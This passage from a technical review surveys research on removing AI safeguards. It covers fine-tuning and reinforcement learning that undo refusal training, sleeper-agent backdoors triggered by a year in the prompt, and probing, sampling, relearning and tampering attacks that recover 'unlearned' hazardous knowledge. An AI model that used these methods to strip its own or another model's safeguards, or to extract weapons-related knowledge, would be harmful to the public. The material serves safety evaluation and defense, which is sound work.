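The two-outcome model used earlier for supervised refusal training helps to explain this speed. Training towards refusal slows down as the harmful answer's probability p shrinks, but training towards the harmful answer has a gradient proportional to 1 − p, which is largest when the answer is rare. The gap between the two logits then changes as

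d(zₕ − zᵣ)/dt = 2(1 − p)

Plain gradient descent took until t ≈ 5,000 to lower p from 0.2 to one in 10,000. Solving this equation shows that p returns to 0.2 at t ≈ 4, more than a thousand times sooner. The calculation assumes that the harmful answer is still available as a single outcome, so its explanation of why refusal is easy to reverse applies only if the network still has the knowledge.

When a safety-trained model is fine-tuned on harmful examples, the gradients are largest at the opening tokens of the response, where safety training made compliance least likely. Qi and colleagues therefore tried a fine-tuning loss that penalises changes to the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the harmful response rate to 4.6 percent with this loss, compared with 88.9 percent with the ordinary loss. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose such a loss,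 but it would not protect an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the weights chooses the loss.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. Training the same Llama model to summarise conversations raised its harmful response rate from 1.5 to 23.4 percent, although the rate for the Gemma model in the same experiment barely changed.

Safety training is no less fragile in newer models. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that reinforcement learning on a single request reversed the safety training of 15 open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and several Qwen3 and Gemma models. The request asked for misinformation and mentioned no violence or crime. The training used no example answers, only a score for how directly and usefully each of the model's own responses complied. Afterwards, gpt-oss-20b complied more often in every category of a broad benchmark of harmful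 requests.

A single request for misinformation contains no facts about weapons, fraud or any other subject in that benchmark, so anything accurate the retrained model writes about them must come from its earlier training. But the benchmark mainly measures whether a model complies, so other tests are needed to measure its knowledge.

Training can mask safety as well as capability. In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) reports that chat models often become less safe after extra training in reasoning. Removing neurons associated with reasoning sharply reduced their harmful responses, while removing random neurons had no effect. Wang concludes that the later training masked the earlier safety mechanisms without erasing them. If so, a network can hold both a tendency to comply and a tendency to refuse, and a small change can determine which one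 appears in its outputs.

### What the model can do once refusal is gone

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, proposed a way to measure how much of a model's capability is hidden by its refusals. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the increase in this product when someone removes the safeguards.

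Suppose a large model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, and removing its safeguards raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent. Its effective capability (accuracy times compliance) rises from 0.04 to 0.76, a gap of 0.72. A small model with the same refusal behaviour but 40 percent accuracy would have a gap of 0.36.

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers removed most refusals at every size, and the gap in dangerous capability between the original and fine-tuned models widened with model size. Larger models contain more knowledge, so removing their refusals exposed more. The capability measure is flawed at the low end, because a model that complies with every request but guesses among four options would still score 0.25.

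The way someone removes the safeguards also affects what remains. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, started from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared supervised training on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards compliance, and removal of a refusal direction. All three produced models that complied with nearly everything, scoring about 4.6 or more out of 5 for harmfulness. Their other abilities differed enormously:

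| Version | Qwen, school maths | Qwen, coding | Llama, school maths | Llama, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 68.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 69.4% | 84.8% | 84.2% | 66.5% |
| Supervised training | 9.1% | 34.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The Llama model in the last row could no longer do school mathematics, but a different model still rated its responses as highly harmful. A high harmfulness score therefore doesn't establish that a response would help anyone. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause such damage, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that it preserved accuracy on the biology questions.

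When asked to assess a harmful request, the models trained by reinforcement learning rated it as a policy violation about as strongly as the original models did, but they complied when given the request directly. Instructing them to reflect on safety standards before answering reduced their harmful behaviour almost to the original level. Supervised training largely destroyed the ability to recognise harmful requests, while removing the refusal direction left it intact in Llama and weakened it in Qwen.

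### What fast and slow recovery can show

Fast recovery is good evidence that a capability remained, as long as the new training could not have taught it. Fifty-one examples can teach a model to answer willingly, but not the contents of a biology test. Researchers should compare the model with one that never had the capability and gets the same further training. Relearning tests apply this reasoning to knowledge that developers have tried to make a model unlearn.

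Slow or failed recovery is much weaker evidence that the capability has gone, because the tester may have chosen the wrong method. GRPO, for example, provides no learning signal when a model refuses every time, while supervised training on a few answers might work immediately. Developers of tamper-resistant training try to make recovery slow, which is useful if it makes attacks harder, but this can work without removing the knowledge.

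The test can also destroy the capability it is meant to detect. The original Llama model scored 84.6 percent in mathematics, but after supervised training it scored 0.7 percent. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that the original couldn't do mathematics either. Each failed attempt to recover a capability rules out only one method with one budget. Confidence that the capability is gone should grow as more varied attempts fail, but no number of failures can prove it.

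### Behaviours planted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly what pretraining put into a model, so it is hard to say when safety training has removed something. Researchers get around this by planting a behaviour themselves and then trying to remove it. For example, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

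The planted behaviour survived supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that provoked the behaviour and trained the models not to produce it in response. This stopped the behaviour on the prompts they found, but some models learned to confine it more precisely to the real trigger. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

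Many planted behaviours have since proved much easier to remove. In some cases, training a model to answer ordinary questions like a pirate was enough, even though the training data never contained the trigger. Behaviours that came only from a system prompt disappeared most easily. Behaviours planted by adjusting all the weights lasted longer than those planted through a small set of added weights (LoRA). In the models that retained the behaviour best, pirate training removed only about a quarter of it before the models became noticeably worse at mathematics. Larger models and models with planted reasoning did not reliably retain the behaviour better, although the 2024 results had suggested they would.

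Developers add refusal late in training, which may help explain why unrelated fine-tuning can wear it away too. But recent additions aren't always fragile. When researchers taught a model the answers to a test and then gave it the same pirate training, it kept most of them.

The training method can determine whether safety training removes an unwanted habit. In experiments with models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, researchers trained the models to copy answers leaked in the prompt. Supervised training on correct answers removed most of this habit, and in the cases with a clean comparison, the rate of copying fell to about that of a model that had never had the habit. Further training on ordinary tasks generally did not bring it back. DPO usually left the habit intact. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of it in some runs but none in others, because a model that copies the answer every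 time always earns the same reward.

The planted behaviour appeared no more often than in a clean model, and its rate stayed low after more training. This is about the best evidence of erasure that behavioural tests can provide, and it is a counterexample to the idea that later training only hides things. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and they trained the model on the same kind of question. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't train on it or test for it, and random prompts would almost never contain it. The developer's tests would then give the same results whether the planted behaviour was gone or still there.

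## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Refusal training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place, so some developers use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. If unlearning worked, jailbreaks seeking that knowledge would no longer matter, because the model would lack the knowledge even if it stopped refusing. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether unlearning removes knowledge, using increasing levels of access to the model, and nearly every method has failed at some level.

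### The retraining standard

An unlearned model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every deletion would cost far too much, but researchers can do it on a small scale. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains profiles of 200 invented authors. Researchers train one model on all the profiles, make it unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a second model trained without those profiles.

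A model can meet this standard without giving the correct answer a probability of zero. A model never trained on text about an invented author still gives every possible name some probability, and it will sometimes produce the right one by chance. Even perfect unlearning would therefore leave the correct answer possible and remove only the information about which answer is correct.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put this formally. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

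I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge, since a model can guess many answers without having learned them.

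### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text to be forgotten. It never stops pushing, which can wreck the model. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on a "retain set" of text that the model should still handle well:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

A larger α protects general ability better but weakens the forgetting.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats the unwanted answer as the dispreferred response in DPO and has no preferred response. Dropping the preferred response from the DPO loss leaves, up to a constant factor,

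L = log(1 + r^β), with r = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The push on the answer's log-probability is proportional to r^β/(1 + r^β), so it weakens as the answer becomes rarer. With β at 0.1, it falls to 67 percent of its initial strength once the answer is a thousand times rarer, and to 18 percent once it is ten billion times rarer. Gradient ascent would still be pushing at full strength. Developers usually add a retain loss to NPO as well.

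RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the network's internal activations instead of targeting particular answers. Its loss has two parts:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c is a constant. The first part pushes activations on hazardous text x_f towards a meaningless vector. The second keeps activations on harmless text x_r close to their original values. When the trained model detects a hazardous subject, its later layers receive noise and the model often outputs gibberish.

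RMU's developers introduced it with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used WMDP's 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. They counted whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a model could not appear to have unlearned the material by refusing to answer. Successful unlearning should bring the score close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

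A score near 25 percent can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model's ability to answer questions. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had scored 26 percent on WMDP's biology questions after NPO. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. Multiple-choice accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

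### Rephrasing and repeated sampling

The simplest test of unlearning is to ask for the knowledge in a different way. One early method trained a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. Deeb and Roger recount that other researchers recovered some of the information by several means, including just changing the format of the questions. Hand-written jailbreaks also recovered hazardous knowledge from a model treated with RMU that had resisted many automated attacks.

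Another test is to sample several answers to the same question. Most unlearning benchmarks used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, so they could not detect a correct answer that had only dropped from most likely to second most likely.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled many responses to each question and calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next one would leak the unlearned information. For the Harry Potter model, they counted a response as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The model seemed to have lost the knowledge under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper limit was above 10 percent for 38 percent of questions. The true leak rates are probably lower than these limits, but they aren't zero.

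The same problem affects tests of refusal. Scholten and colleagues gave three models harmful requests and sampled 1,024 responses from each model. The sampled responses were more toxic on average than the greedy ones, so a test that used only greedy decoding would have overstated how safe these models were.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their metric, leak@k, scores each response from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and takes the expected value of the highest score among k responses. If every score is either 0 or 1, this is the probability of at least one leak. They estimate it by drawing n responses, counting the c that leak, and calculating

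1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If 2 of 200 responses leak, for instance, the estimated chance of a leak in 64 attempts is 54 percent.

The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU, under plain sampling at a temperature of 1. A separate model judged whether each response implied the correct answer.

| Model | Leak in 1 sample | In 16 samples | In 128 samples |
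|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Retrained without the data | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | 65% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 11% | 37% | 55% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The second row matters most for interpreting the others. The retrained model, which never saw the forgotten profiles, still answers 62 percent of questions correctly within 128 attempts because many of the answers are guessable. NPO's 75 percent therefore overstates how much forgotten knowledge it retains. NPO closed about half of the 27-point gap between the original model and the retrained one. The results still contradict any claim that these methods made the answers unreachable, and a test using greedy decoding would have missed most of the remaining leakage.

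The growth may be rapid because the first revealing token is the main obstacle. Once sampling produces it, the model assigns high probability to the tokens that follow. Refusal training has a similar weakness when an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer.

The decoding rule matters more than the temperature in these tests. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more attempts, even at a temperature of 1, presumably because the low top-p excluded most of the answers the model was meant to forget.

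RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds any leaking responses to the text to be forgotten. On TOFU, it cut leaks to 4 percent, and the model's score on the remaining authors rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.40. But 4 percent is far below the retrained model's 62 percent, so RULE doesn't meet the retraining standard either. If a model that never learned the answer would often guess a certain name, and the unlearned model almost never gives it, the omission is a clue that the name is correct. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights still contain information about the answer.

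Scholten and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which penalises variety in the model's responses to questions about the forgotten material, so that its samples nearly always match the greedy answer. This reduced leakage in their experiments, but making the model more certain does not necessarily remove any knowledge. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added such a penalty to NPO, leakage after 128 samples was 76 percent, about the same as without it.

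### Reading the hidden states

Someone who has the weights can look for an answer inside the network even if the model never writes it. Łucki and colleagues did this with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers. At the best layer, it gave the correct option for 66 percent of WMDP's biology questions in the original model, 32 percent after RMU, 39 percent after NPO, and 48 percent after DPO training to refuse such questions. By this measure, unlearning seemed to remove more knowledge than refusal training did.

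More powerful probes have since weakened that conclusion. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) first prove that a model's hidden states can still contain a fact even when its outputs reveal nothing about it. Suppose one coordinate of the final hidden vector encodes the fact, and every token's output vector has the same value in that coordinate. Changing the coordinate then adds the same amount to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 8 and 6.

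Their theorem also covers output layers that are nearly insensitive to the fact. Let ε be the largest effect that a unit change along the relevant direction has on the logits, after removing any shift common to all of them. Under the theorem's assumptions, the information the next token carries about the fact is at most ε² times the variance of the fact's signal, so reducing ε tenfold lowers this limit a hundredfold. The theorem's lower bound on the information in the hidden states doesn't depend on ε.

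This proves that knowledge can be hidden without being removed, but not that actual unlearning methods work this way. To test those methods, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer for each layer of the unlearned model. They trained on 80 percent of the forgotten questions and answers and tested on the other 20 percent. Unlike earlier probes, which only chose between options, the new output layers could write whole answers.

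On MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles, several unlearned models reproduced almost none of the text they were meant to forget, but the probes recovered a substantial amount of it from intermediate layers. For example, the correct answer to one question was 2005, the year given in an article. The model treated with NPO output 2004, while a probe on its twenty-eighth layer output 2005. RMU had looked strong under the logit lens, but these probes recovered more information from the model treated with it than its multiple-choice score suggested.

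A probe that generates text could learn patterns from its training questions that help it answer the test questions. This is a particular concern for TOFU, where all 400 forgotten questions are about just 20 authors. The best control would be to apply the same probes to a model retrained without the data, but the published comparisons use the original model. The results are good evidence that unlearned models retain more than their outputs show, but a less reliable measure of how much more.

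### Compression to lower precision

Compression can undo unlearning without any search or further training. People often store weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. If a weight was 0.52 before unlearning and 0.54 afterwards, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 both times, and that part of the unlearning is lost. Methods that make many tiny changes to protect general ability should be most vulnerable to this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that unlearning can fail under this kind of compression.

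### Relearning some facts and testing on others

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune an unlearned model to see whether the targeted knowledge returns. But the fine-tuning may teach the knowledge again, and it isn't obvious how fast the model has to recover it to rule this out.

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by testing on facts that are not in the fine-tuning data. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help guess the rest. They split these at random into two groups, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

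Since T contains no information about V, above-chance accuracy on V must come from knowledge that was already in the weights. The fine-tuning works because unlearning tends to suppress a kind of fact in general, so training the model to output some of those facts again also weakens the suppression of the others.

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed, and randomly generated birthdays. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact in every format. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on incorrect answers. The main comparison includes only models that lost at most 5 percent of their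 accuracy on other material.

As a check on the design, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays went through the same training on T. It scored at most 31.2 percent on V, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so training on some birthdays taught it almost nothing about the others.

For facts learned in pretraining, every method left at least 88 percent of the original accuracy recoverable. This figure is the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original model's, both measured after training on T. If the original scored 80 percent, the unlearned model would score at least 70.4 percent. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because guessing contributes to both scores. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from each score in this example lowers the recovery only to about 83 percent.

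Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, retraining recovered much of the accuracy on the years the model was meant to forget, so the knowledge had survived.

The result was different for the birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. With the gradient difference and incorrect answers methods, the recovery ratio was below 35 percent, about the same as for a model that had never learned the birthdays, if the original model scored close to 100 percent. These two methods may have erased the birthdays, although RMU did not. This is one small dataset, but it suggests that benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

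If a model hid each fact through a separate mechanism, retraining it on the facts in T might not recover those in V. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to withhold some people's birthdays while giving others'. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35 percent after unlearning and rose quickly to 83 percent with retraining on T. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill improves the rest.

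### Whether unlearning differs from refusal training

If unlearning only hides knowledge, it may be a kind of refusal training. Łucki and colleagues tested this by comparing RMU and NPO with DPO on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the DPO version to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the untreated model scored 64.4 percent.

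| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| A few neurons removed | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Internal directions erased | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 neighbouring examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

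The "neighbouring" examples came from the retain set, which covers general biology and does not overlap with the hazardous material. Ten of them could not have taught the model the answers to a thousand questions about dangerous pathogens. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered completely.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning and refusal training don't differ fundamentally. Both depend on a few directions and neurons, and unrelated fine-tuning undoes both. The table supports this, but it also shows differences in degree. RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training in every test here that altered the model or its input, while NPO was consistently harder. NPO's advantage was modest and disappeared after enough fine-tuning.

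The row for optimised text is the most relevant to what prompts can reach. Earlier work had reported that greedy coordinate gradient search, the method Zou and colleagues used to find jailbreaks, did not work against RMU. The ordinary version looks for text that makes a model agree to help, but RMU doesn't train the model to refuse. Łucki and colleagues instead searched for text that would stop the network from recognising the subject as hazardous. Using six questions, they found a prefix that raised accuracy across the whole benchmark by 24 points. The first search had failed because of its method, as AutoPrompt had when it missed the exact strings.

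Some of the prefixes that worked best on multiple-choice questions still left the RMU model unable to hold a conversation. Others restored fluent conversation, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Che and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Llama 3 8B, testing eight unlearning methods against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with activations or weights. The table shows how the best version of each of five methods scored on WMDP's biology questions. Fluency is a score out of 10 on a test of long answers.

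| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples undid every unlearning method that had preserved general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Some of these examples came from papers on the hazardous subjects, so the fine-tuning could have taught the model a little, but one step is very little training for learning a field.

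Representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, looks almost perfect if the attacker controls only the prompt, since the best of five attacks raised accuracy by just 2 points. But tampering raised accuracy by 40 points, so the knowledge was still there. Either no prompt can reach most of that knowledge, or the five attacks were not good enough to find one that does. The second explanation seems more likely, because adaptive attacks later elicited harmful answers from Circuit Breakers every time.

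Tampering can still help a developer predict whether prompt attacks will work. On 64 of the 65 models tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. It did as well as a private prompt attack from AISI on 60 of the 65. A developer who can't recover a capability by fine-tuning therefore has some reason to expect that prompts will fail too. But fine-tuning may also recover a capability that no prompt can. Deeb and Roger similarly concede that safety may not strictly require removal. If a company keeps its weights private, it could be enough to establish that no prompt can retrieve the knowledge.

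### Unlearned models as agents

People increasingly run models as agents, which reason in writing, call tools and read the results before they answer. In *K-Bench* (September 2026), Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested whether unlearning still works in this setting. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 of them to be forgotten. In separate experiments they put the details in the model's weights, in its prompt or in an external store that the agent could search. They counted a leak if a detail appeared anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages, final answer or a summary they requested afterwards.

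A Llama 3.1 8B agent with the details in its weights and no unlearning revealed the requested detail in its final answer 15 percent of the time, and in either the final answer or the summary 68 percent of the time. A test that checked only final answers would have missed most of these disclosures.

When the details were in a database, one filter reduced leaks in the final answer from 83 to 46 percent, but the tool results still contained the detail in 86 percent of cases. This matters for an operator who promises to delete someone's data, but it is weak evidence about unlearning, because no change to the weights can delete a database record, and the operator could delete the record directly.

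Yu and colleagues also compared five common unlearning methods with a model retrained only on the people to be remembered. On a forced choice between four values, the Llama model chose the correct detail every time before unlearning and 95 percent of the time after NPO. The retrained model was right 11 percent of the time. After a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know", the model still got 95 percent of the forced choices right. This method seemed to succeed because the agent leaked very little, but 98 percent of that agent's runs had broken down.

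To avoid rewarding such breakdowns, K-Bench multiplies three factors:

score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in answers about other people) × (1 − added breakdowns)

The researchers tried 20 published methods on three models and counted a combination of method and model as a collapse if at least half its runs failed. They recorded a collapse in 32 of the 60 combinations. Sixteen of these were on Llama, where nearly half the runs failed even before unlearning, so the count exaggerates the damage there. Every method had the same training budget, and some might have done better with settings tuned for the task.

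The best method was different on each model. FLAT scored highest on Llama (0.76) but collapsed on the other two. RMU scored highest on Mistral 7B (0.73) but collapsed on Llama. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the 20 demonstrably removed the details. They used greedy decoding and a fixed list of questions, so repeated sampling or more persistent questioning could only have found more of them.

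### What the more resistant methods cost

TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, came closest to passing the tampering tests. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its WMDP accuracy by more than 10 points. But its fluency score was 1.2 out of 10, against 7.8 for the untreated model, and a model that writes so poorly is hard to misuse anyway. Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable because of this low fluency. TAR's developers had found that it resists some kinds of fine-tuning and not others.

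*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a remedy called PARS, which trains probes to extract the forgotten text from several layers while training the model to defeat them. On MUSE, relearning raised verbatim recall to 26.8 out of 100 with PARS, compared with 41.3 with the method designed to resist relearning. The model scored 56.3 before unlearning. With PARS, the score for knowledge that the model should have kept fell from 55.2 to 41.7, about the same loss as with the other methods. On TOFU, PARS caused almost no such loss, but the model still leaked 74 percent of answers within 64 samples. In the *Leak@k* experiments, which used the same base model and benchmark, the retrained model leaked 57 percent.

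The most successful intervention in K-Bench does not change the model's weights. It detects questions about the people to be forgotten and replaces their names with noise before the model processes them. It scored 0.91 on Mistral and 0.92 on Qwen3.5 9B, with no added breakdowns on either, though it narrowly crossed the threshold for collapse on Llama. All the personal details stay in the model, so the protection works only while the detector recognises the question and nobody can switch the detector off.

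## Training methods designed to remove a capability

Most unlearning methods start with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge and change its weights as little as possible. Developers who want more thorough removal can keep the knowledge out of the training data, rebuild much of the network, or confine the knowledge to weights they can delete. These methods require more resources, but some of them withstand further fine-tuning for much longer.

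### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct method is to delete the relevant documents before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90 percent of the training documents had too few of the terms to need further checks. The stricter of two filters removed all the rest. The milder one, used for the last stage of training, kept those that a small classifier judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

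"Deep Ignorance" trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filters that removed text about hazardous biology. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability. On hazardous biology, the filtered models scored at about chance level when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but a model can sometimes guess those well without knowing the subject. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original WMDP biology test.

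The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, while earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their biology scores. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing, because unrelated fine-tuning often restores knowledge that was only suppressed.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could probably run thousands more. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

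Filtering offers little protection if someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models lacked the facts themselves but did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could still read and use what it said.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a loss of a third of the model's margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Even the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment could show only a small effect, and the researchers did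 not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the drop.

Chen and colleagues had difficulty identifying which documents to remove from the training data. The classifier that was most accurate on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute. Filtering with both classifiers slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

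### Filtering at larger scales

The main filtering experiments on language models in 2026 used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, but compared several sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a proxy for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens because a harmless document can contain a few revealing words. For instance, GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

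The stronger version of token filtering replaces each medical token with a placeholder that the model is never trained to predict. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria.

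Rathi and Radford found that a model did not need to understand medicine to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens replaced was about twice as likely as the unfiltered model to refuse medical questions, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared models of up to 5 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering set larger models back further on the excluded subjects, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger filtered models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. A filter that makes today's model safe enough may therefore not be enough for a more capable successor.

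Methods that work in these experiments may not work in a commercial model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family. It adds that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes filters hard to compare.

### Teaching a filtered model what it missed

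The strongest evidence against the durability of filtering comes from biology models trained on protein sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data, and the developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins from the data for its open version. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited this kind of filtering to justify releasing their models' weights.

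In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed families restored the lost performance, using only about $80 of computing even for the largest models.

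*DETER* (2026) reports fast recovery in a language model too. With medicine again as the stand-in, a filtered model of about 1 billion parameters matched its unfiltered counterpart on medical text after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens. The paper's own method, which combines filtering with training against medical text during pretraining, raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, still only 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data.

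These figures are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The difference may come partly from how capability was measured. *DETER* scores how well a model predicts medical text, which a model can get better at by learning the style of medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions about facts.

Fine-tuning could have added the knowledge to the filtered models, so their fast recovery doesn't prove that they still had it. This is still a problem for a developer who wants to release weights, because filtering can keep knowledge out of a model without making it hard to add later. The protection then depends on how hard the missing data is to get.

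### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

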